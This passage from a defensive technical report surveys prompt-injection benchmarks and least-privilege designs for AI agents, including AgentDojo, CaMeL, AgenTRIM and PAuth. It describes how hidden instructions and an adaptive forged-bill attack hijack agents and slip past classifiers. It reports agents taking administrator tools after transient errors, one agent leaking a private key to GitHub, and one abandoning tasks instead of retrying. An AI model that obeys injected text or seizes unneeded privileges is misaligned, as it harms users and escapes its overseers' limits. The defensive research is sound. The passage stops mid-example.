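One way to limit an agent to the tools each task needs is to have the model choose them before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in four simulated settings: an office suite, Slack messaging, a travel agency and a bank. It included 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing the tasks and goals within each setting produced 629 security cases.

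In the main attack, the attacker hid a message in an email, web page or file, posing as the user and asking the agent to do something else first. Ordinary code then checked whether the attack had succeeded, for example by looking for the transfer the attacker had requested. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection might have fooled it too.

GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed 69.0% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. Without added defences, it carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of the security cases. Weaker models were often harder to exploit, partly because they failed at the attacker's tasks too. Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in 1% of cases, but it completed only a quarter of the users' tasks.

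The tool filter works as follows:

1. The model receives the user's request and the list of all available tools, but none of the user's emails or files.
2. It names the tools that the request requires. For "summarise my emails", this is the tool for reading mail.
3. The host program removes the others for the rest of the task.
4. The agent reads the emails. If one of them contains an order to forward a security code, the agent has no tool for sending mail.

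The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The attacker can't influence the choice in step 2 because his text hasn't arrived yet. The filter suited AgentDojo well because many of AgentDojo's tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something.

In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs its payment tool. If GPT-4o had obeyed the attacker in those cases as often as it did overall, and never in the others, the attack success rate would have been roughly 8%. The measured rate was 7.5%, which suggests that the filter stopped nearly every attack it could and that the remaining attacks used tools the agent needed for its task.

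The filter also fails when the tools can't be planned in advance because each step depends on the result of the one before. A third weakness, which AgentDojo did not test, appears when a user gives an agent several tasks in one conversation. An attacker can hide an instruction to wait until a later task makes the needed tool available.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's attacks were fixed texts, and a real attacker can rewrite a text that fails. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the rewriting. Their attacker uses a second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and knows neither which defence it faces nor how the agent reasons. It learns only how often each text succeeded:

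1. The attacking model reads a ranked list of earlier texts with the number of successes for each.
2. It suggests why some worked better than others and what kind of defence might be present.
3. It writes one new text, usually by changing or combining the best ones.
4. The test program places the new text in a bill, review or message, runs the agent on several users' requests that involve it, and adds the result to the list.

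The attacker gets six rounds. Ma and colleagues tested the attack against ten defences on five models, using 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's settings. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, an older small model that is easy to attack.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
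| Reminder | Puts a warning before every tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results and tells the model not to obey them | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
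| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Rules based on the user's request limit the tool calls | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | A plan based on the user's request limits the tool calls | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from outside text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Checks where each value in a tool call came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

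The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because the rules required a newly written text, even when an existing text worked better. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better.

Testing only with fixed attacks can be misleading. PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. In one case involving a bill, the fixed attack was an "important message" asking for a transfer, and PIGuard deleted most of it. The adaptive attack looked like part of the bill, with a fee of 0.01 and a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard detected no sentence that read like an order and let the whole bill through, and the agent paid the attacker.

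The four defences at the bottom of the table limit what the agent can do, so they don't have to recognise an attack. They were the most effective against attacks, but they also blocked legitimate work. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o mini and let no more than 1.8% through on any of the five models, but GPT-4o mini completed only 26.3% of its tasks under it. Progent seemed to block little legitimate work in this test, but on a second set of more open-ended tasks it cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. Deriving the right permissions from a user's request is evidently still hard.

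Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user had left to outside text, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the user had left more. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill, and 54.2% where the user only told the agent to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from just 24 cases, but the success rates for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same order without any defence. An attacker's text can pass for ordinary content when the user has asked the agent to follow the instructions in that content.

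The choice of model mattered at least as much as the defence. Without a defence, the adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 8.7% of cases and against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.8%. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences in their results mean little.

### Rates from the developers' own tests

Developers publish injection tests of their newest models in system cards, the reports released with them. The 2026 cards show large improvements, but the rates depend heavily on the setting.

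When Claude Opus 4.8 controlled a browser without Anthropic's additional safeguards, 31.5% of injection attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. On the same test, the rate was 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on sale at the time. With the safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, or to zero in all 129 test environments when the model answered without extended reasoning. On coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, Digital Applied (2026) gives rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for the newer Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside company.

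In OpenAI's August tests, users' direct attempts to override GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Instructions hidden in outside material, such as emails, web pages and files, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol and in 3.32% and 2.94% against its sister models Terra and Luna. An attack through the supplier's email would be of this hidden kind, which worked about 75 times as often against Sol as direct attempts did. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. Jailbreaks are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules, so this is only weak evidence of how well Astra resists instructions hidden in someone else's email.

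These percentages aren't a fair way to rank the companies' models, because each company chose its own attacks and settings. They also don't measure the chance of a breach in real use. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests.

### The same tests without any tools

In AgentDojo, attacks that try to send an email or move money would succeed 0% of the time against a rewriting tool, whatever the model or attack, because the host program has no code for those actions. That score wouldn't show that the model had resisted the attacks. The tool would also fail most of the users' tasks, since it couldn't book a hotel or pay a bill.

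The benchmarks provide much less evidence about the harm that a text-only tool can do. Debenedetti and colleagues mention an attack that even strict isolation of tools would not stop, in which a hotel's listing contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel. The agent makes no forbidden tool call, but the user gets a corrupted answer. A hidden line that makes a rewriting tool change an account number in an email works the same way.

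None of these studies measured how often a hidden line changes the meaning of a rewritten text. The closest measurement is how often agents still completed the user's own task, which for GPT-4o fell from 69.0% to 50.1% under attack. But those agents were doing tasks other than rewriting, and some may have failed because they were carrying out the attacker's task. A model that resists orders to forward mail will probably also resist some orders to change a number. AutoDojo's forged bill is a reason for doubt, because it worked by not looking like an order.

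### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent can also misuse its powers when nobody is attacking it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied whether agents choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Three of the tools are ordinary, and the other three are more powerful, for example because they use administrator rights or skip a safety check. Any one of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a powerful one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this for each scenario.

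The simulation also made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, such as a busy server. A second call to the same tool worked, and the powerful tools always worked the first time. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a case against it if it used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

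In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B tried the advisers' enrolment tool and received an error with an instruction to retry. Although two other ordinary enrolment tools were available, it switched at once to an administrator's tool that bypasses enrolment rules, and then told the user it had used an "administrative override".

Tool failures drove much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 of the 544 cases. It did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. A temporary error is not evidence that the job needs a more powerful tool, but agents often responded as if it were. Real services often fail, so a test in which every tool works would miss most of the problem.

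### Prompting and training

Yang and colleagues told the agents to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level before moving up. These instructions reduced the use of powerful tools, but the effect weakened as failures accumulated.

Ordinary safety training did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested two small models trained with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. The training cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests gives a model no grounds for refusing a harmless one, such as enrolling a student.

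Training aimed at the problem did better. The researchers first trained models on examples that compared the tools' permissions and treated temporary errors as temporary. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is scored. Models scored highest for finishing with ordinary tools and were penalised for using a powerful tool too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering reached 18.9%.

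A trained agent that still chooses a more powerful tool than the task requires in about a fifth of cases needs an outside limit. The scoring rule also doesn't count it as a failure when an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second attempt with any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The training even gave agents some credit for doing this.

### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

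Telling an agent how powerful each tool is might help it choose better. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to every tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They compared this label with the least-privilege instruction that Yang and colleagues used, with the label and instruction together, and with an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time.

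The privilege labels made most agents less likely to move to a powerful tool too early. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, did this in 38.4% of cases without labels and in 19.1% with them. The irrelevant labels did not significantly reduce the rate for any model and raised it for two, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

But much of the improvement was only a delay in switching to powerful tools. When the task was to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B without help tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then switched to the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and that worked.

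Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted how often the agent finished the job without using a powerful tool at all:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
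| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The problem is larger than ToolPrivBench's main score suggests if we count every case in which a model used a powerful tool at some point. Without help, Kimi K2.5 moved to a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of cases, but it used one at some point in 87.3%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 5.7% and 16.0%.

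A low figure in the table can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of cases without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This left the user's task undone, but the agent took no power it didn't need. Llama-3.1-8B instead often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, and did so more often with labels.

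The labels in the experiment separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones perfectly in every scenario, which labels on real products may not do. When the researchers replaced 30% of the cost figures with random numbers for two of the models, most of the benefit remained. This suggests that the labels can tolerate some honest mistakes, but also that an agent may follow a false label, so an attacker must not be able to write the labels. The study ran each condition only once, and its baseline rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the original benchmark.

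Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforced limits but cannot replace them. Labels and instructions both leave the agent able to use the powerful tools. A rewriting tool that cannot make tool calls has no stronger tool to turn to when something fails. If the provider's server is busy, ordinary code in the host program, not the model, decides whether to resend the request or show the user an error.

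## Can an agent that needs wide access use the same design inside?

An agent that sends mail needs its mail tool, but its developer can keep that tool away from the model that reads strangers' text. One way is to split the agent between two models, one of which works much like a rewriting tool.

### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the steps and makes tool calls, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The host program passes material between them under placeholder names.

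Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email. The same steps work if the user asks for a more polite version of the supplier's email:

1. The host program gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model makes a tool call to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The host program fetches and stores the email. The privileged model learns only that `$VAR1` now exists.
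4. The privileged model asks the host program to have the quarantined model make `$VAR1` more polite.
5. The host program sends the quarantined model this instruction and the email's text, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model asks the host program to display `$VAR2`.

In step 5, the quarantined model receives a text and an instruction and returns a new text, as a rewriting tool does. If it follows the hidden line in the email, it may write a request for the password file, but the host program only stores the output. The privileged model may have a tool for opening that file, but it never reads the hidden line.

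The host program must therefore never pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model. Willison allows one exception, for questions with a fixed set of answers. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of five categories, ordinary code can check that the answer is one of the five before passing it on. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't add an instruction to it.

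Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model defeats it. It also treats everything the user types as trusted. If a user pastes the supplier's email into the request, as people do with rewriting tools, the hidden line goes directly to the privileged model, which has the tools.

### A program written in advance

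In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs that follow one rule: once an agent has read outside text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

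In one design, the privileged model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The program needs three lines, shown here with simplified names:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
message  = quarantined_model("format this", schedule)
send_email(message, to="john.doe@company.com")
```

Now suppose an attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation and written in its description that any AI system should email the user's contact list to an outside address.

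1. The first line fetches the day's entries, including the invitation. No model has read them yet.
2. The second line gives the entries to the quarantined model. Even if the model obeys the attacker, it has no tool for reading contacts or sending mail, so it can only return a different text.
3. The third line sends that text to John Doe, whose address was in the program before the attacker's text arrived.

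The attacker can't add an action or change the recipient, but he can choose every word of the message. He could change a meeting time in the message from two o'clock to four, or add a link to a fake login page, and the boss would receive it from the user's address. A rewriting tool has the same problem with tampered text, but its user normally sees the result before sending it. This program sends the email immediately unless the developer adds a step for the user to check it.

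Three of the other designs each remove a different kind of access:

- **Plan-then-execute** removes the power to choose new actions after reading outside text. The model first fixes the list of tool calls, then reads the results and fills in the blanks. For the schedule, it would fix the calendar call, the email call and John Doe's address, and leave the message blank. An injection can still control whatever the plan leaves blank.
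- **Map-reduce** removes one document's influence over how the agent handles the others. To find this month's invoices, a separate model without tools reads each file and answers yes or no. A malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice but can't affect the answers about other files. The agent then emails the matching files to the accounts department. This last step is safe only if the model that sends the email attaches the files without reading them.
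- **Context minimisation** removes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give him a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the host program deletes the request before the model writes its reply. A rewriting tool can't do this, because it needs the passage until the end.

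### Tracking where data came from

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind identified a weakness in Willison's two-model design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. A hidden line in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

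*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the researchers' solution, a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes its program in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL's interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags, so an address extracted from the notes still counts as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy may allow email to trusted addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

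CaMeL's tags record where data came from, which ordinary tool calls don't do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a manipulated model can send secrets in an email that looks normal, but CaMeL can block that email based on where its contents came from. The paper also recommends replacing Python with a language built for security, since even restricted Python keeps features that make programs hard to check.

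CaMeL doesn't stop outside text from influencing a choice already in the program. If the program pays a bill when the supplier's email describes it as overdue, the supplier can trigger the payment by writing "overdue".

### Security and task completion with CaMeL

Sources disagree about how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the AgentDojo benchmark as comparable to an unprotected agent's. But in the later AutoDojo tests, CaMeL more than halved GPT-4o mini's task completion.

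Results from October suggest that the design's drawbacks depend partly on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which an orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists. They divided AgentDojo's tools among the specialists, such as one for email and one for the calendar, and ran 949 attack cases for each model and set-up. The table shows the attack success rates.

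| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded in the middle column all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues illustrated this with a request to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. An attacker had put an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

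1. The database agent fetched the records. Its privileged model never read them.
2. The orchestrator had a quarantined model summarise the records. Its own privileged model never read the summary.
3. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so its privileged model read the attacker's text. It wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the attacker.

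Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving each request between agents separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data field. The researchers ran all these tests without CaMeL's data policies, so the low rates come only from keeping outside text away from the models that plan.

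On 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, another test for teams of agents, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

CaMeL makes tasks harder because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL needs a description of the format in advance, so the researchers had to add one to every tool.

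CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion without any measured gain in security, because no attack had succeeded against the unprotected model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling that model immune, since attacks that adapt to it might still work.

### Hiding tools until a step needs them

A developer can also leave one model in charge and narrow its access as it works. Many agents start with far more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. One common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the user can reach.

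AgenTRIM, a system from Fujitsu's research labs, adjusts the available tools at every step. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, describe two stages. Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM finds its tools by reading the code and running each one. It then labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. While the agent works, AgenTRIM handles each step as follows:

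1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls.
2. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps access to all the low-risk tools.
3. If they are all high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed. If it proposed a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.
4. A separate language model judges each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning.

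On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgenTRIM cut the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. Without an attack, the agent completed 77.1% of its tasks, up from 71.1%, possibly because the progress summaries keep it from repeating the same call. In the same tests, AgentDojo's own tool filter let 4.6% of attacks succeed and reduced task completion to 62.8%. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

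Most of the remaining successes came from one attack, which told the agent to visit a website. It worked about half the time because AgenTRIM classed opening a web page as low-risk. This label is questionable, since a web address can carry private data out, as happened in Superhuman Mail. Betser and colleagues say organisations can change the labels to suit their own risks.

The judge is another possible weakness. Its summary draws partly on what the tools returned, so an attacker's text might influence it. The tests used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt.

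*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, which uses fixed rules instead of a judge. Developers record what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what approval it requires. The host program works out the steps from the current state to the user's goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. For example, the email-sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

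To choose a route, the host program gives each one a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading counts as a risk of 0, a reversible change as 1 and an irreversible action as 4. The developer sets λ, which determines how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid risk. A route with a single irreversible action scores 1 + 4λ and a route with three read-only steps scores 3, so the host program prefers the read-only route when λ is above 0.5.

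The main test used 100 simulated tools and an artificial agent that obeyed every injected instruction if the tool it needed was available. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the next useful tools, without considering risk, cut the attack success rate to 25%. Causal gating with λ set to 2 cut it to zero, and the agent still completed every task. At λ = 0.5, the host program sometimes chose a risky shortcut and then withheld the unapproved tool, so the agent got stuck and completed only 89% of its tasks.

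Seven real models produced the same fall from 25% to zero. The 25% mostly reflects how Iyer and Suresh Babu built the test, because 20 of the 80 tasks under attack contained a dangerous shortcut. They have not yet tried causal gating on someone else's benchmark.

The method also depends on preventing attackers from approving actions. When the researchers let injected text mark an action as approved, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Causal gating also doesn't check what the agent does with a tool once it is available, so the agent could still send the wrong text with an approved email tool.

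### Checking the amount and the recipient

An agent that pays bills needs its payment tool, so hiding the tool can't prevent every wrong payment. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises OAuth, the standard way for websites to give other programs access to a user's account. OAuth can permit an agent to transfer money, but normally without specifying the amount or the recipient. The paper proposes an alternative, PAuth, which authorises only the exact operations that the user's task requires.

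Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of his Citi credit card balance from his Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task digitally, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program. Ordinary code then works out which call the bank should expect. This model reads nothing from outside, so an injection in an email can't reach it.
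3. Citi returns a balance of $1,200, with a digital signature that the agent can't forge.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that $1,200 is over the limit and calculates a quarter of it. The amounts match, so Chase makes the payment.
5. If an injection makes the agent request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user before doing anything.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo's. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 to ask the user for approval, so a user who approves everything would still let them through.

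When the researchers wrote out every detail in the task descriptions, PAuth authorised all 100 tasks without asking the user. With the original wording, it authorised 71. The other 29 left out details, such as which channels to add a new colleague to, so PAuth needed the user's approval.

Rewriting a text and sending it would also need approval, because no server can predict the exact words a model will produce. The agent could instead rewrite the text before the user signs the task and include the finished version in it, but the user would then have to notice any tampering. PAuth assumes that users review every task carefully. It also requires websites to adopt it, and lets every website involved in a task read the whole task.

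### Five levels of least privilege

These systems limit different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, divides least privilege for agents into five levels, which we can use to compare the systems. In the table's examples, a user has asked an agent to make the supplier's email more polite and send it to a colleague in accounts.

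| Level | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | It has mail tools but no payment tool |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs a tool | It can't send anything until the new version is ready |
| Argument | The details of a call, such as the recipient or amount | It can send only to the colleague in accounts |
| Data | How much a tool returns to the model | It receives this email and not the whole mailbox |
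| Delegation | What a helper agent may do | The helper that rewrites the text can't send mail |

AgenTRIM and causal gating mainly limit which tools an agent has and when it can call them, while PAuth and CaMeL's policies check the arguments in those calls. The two-model design limits what data reaches the privileged model and what the quarantined model can do. A developer can combine these methods, for example by hiding the payment tool until the agent needs it and then checking the amount.

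Even an agent with limits at every level can learn something it shouldn't by combining permitted information. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and infers a relationship that no single source reveals. Limits on individual tools don't prevent this, and the survey found no settled solution.

A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. It found several minimal sets, each allowing different operations, for about 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. Risk ratings often don't show which set to choose. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to one set that reaches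 11 functions and another that reaches 355.

Surapani and colleagues say that tests of least privilege should measure false denials (legitimate actions that the system refuses) and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. They also want tests to report delays, compatibility with existing access systems and whether a usable record of the agent's actions survives. The three tests of narrowed access cover parts of this list. Betser and colleagues report delay and cost, Iyer and Suresh Babu count tasks that failed because a necessary tool stayed hidden, and Sharma and colleagues count tasks that needed approval. None of the three tested how well people judge the approval requests.

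## What does withholding access cost, and when should more be granted?

Suppose the supplier's email says, "You agreed in March to pay within 14 days." A text-only tool can make that sentence more polite, but it can't open the March contract to check whether the company agreed to this. It also can't look up a fact online, match the wording of earlier letters, apply a house style stored in a file, or edit a folder of documents. The user has to do these things by hand or with other software.

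Copying a sentence from a contract into the tool might take 45 seconds. Someone who does this 40 times a day spends half an hour on it and may switch to an agent that can read everything. A developer who refuses every request for more access can therefore leave users less safe than one who finds a narrow way to meet those requests.

### Five feature requests

The table lists the least access needed for each of five features users might request. In each case, the tool becomes an agent when the model, rather than the user or ordinary code, starts choosing the operations and receiving their results.

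| Request | Smallest grant | The tool becomes an agent if |
|---|---|---|
| Open a .docx file | The host program can read the one file the user picks | The model can choose files to open |
| Save the result | The host program can write to the one location the user picks | The model decides what to save and where |
| Apply a style guide | None: the host program adds a stored copy to the input | The model searches the company's files for rules |
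| Rewrite 200 files | The host program can read one folder and write to a new one | The model explores the folder and decides what to change |
| Verify a quotation online | None: the user looks it up and pastes in the result | The model runs searches and reads the pages |

To open a file, the user picks it in the system's file dialog, and the host program passes its contents to the worker, much as the command shell does for `cat < file`. A .docx file can contain comments and deleted text that the user doesn't see, so the worker should extract only the visible text. It should do this inside its sandbox, because an attacker may have written the file.

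A rewriting tool can save its result without giving the model file access, because the host program can write the file when the user clicks "Save". Saving to a new file also preserves the original if the rewrite is bad. For AI applications that do have to write files, the non-profit security group OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) advises developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to build a tool that does only that, because a tool that runs shell commands could do almost anything else as well.

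A text-rewriting tool can apply a style guide without new access if the host program includes the guide in every request. A 20-page guide adds roughly 10,000 words to each request, which costs money. The host program should store a copy of the guide instead of fetching it from a shared page, since anyone who can edit that page could add an instruction for the model. Someone then has to replace the copy when the guide changes.

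To rewrite 200 files, ordinary code can go through the folder and send the model one file per request, as in the map-reduce design, so a malicious file can corrupt only its own rewrite. If only the rude letters need rewriting, the same code can first have the model answer yes or no to whether each letter is rude, then send back only those that are.

Reviewing the results is harder. At two minutes per file, 200 rewrites take nearly seven hours to check, and any of them could contain a changed account number. The host program can help by first listing the files in which numbers, names or links changed.

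Verifying a quotation is the request that most naturally leads to an agent. The model would choose search terms, read the results and perhaps search again. It would then have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: a private passage, pages written by strangers, and searches that can carry data out.

If the user does the search and pastes in a page, that page may contain a hidden instruction, but the model still can't contact anyone. A developer can save the user some work with a button that sends only the highlighted quotation to one search service and shows the results to the user but not to the model. The service does receive the quotation.

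### The case for broader access

An agent could do all five jobs from a one-sentence instruction, and it would save considerable work on larger jobs. Adobe uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages, which nobody could do by pasting pages into a text box.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). However, users who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and the figure measures the benefit of fewer interruptions, not of wider access.

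Models also resist prompt injection better than they used to. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even with auto mode off and no approval prompts, attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, at 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

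The testers had optimised these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker could adapt them to the newer ones. But the results weaken the claim that any agent with broad access is an easy target.

A company may reasonably accept a small risk from an agent that saves hours of work, but the same risk is harder to justify if the agent only saves the user from pasting in a sentence.

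### Fixed limits and dangerous combinations

Researchers at Brown University argue that fixed limits suit agents badly. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a leak that they observed with Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. A developer asks the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one. The file contains a private key for an online service.
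2. The developer then asks the agent to publish the project on GitHub.
3. The agent publishes everything, including the key.

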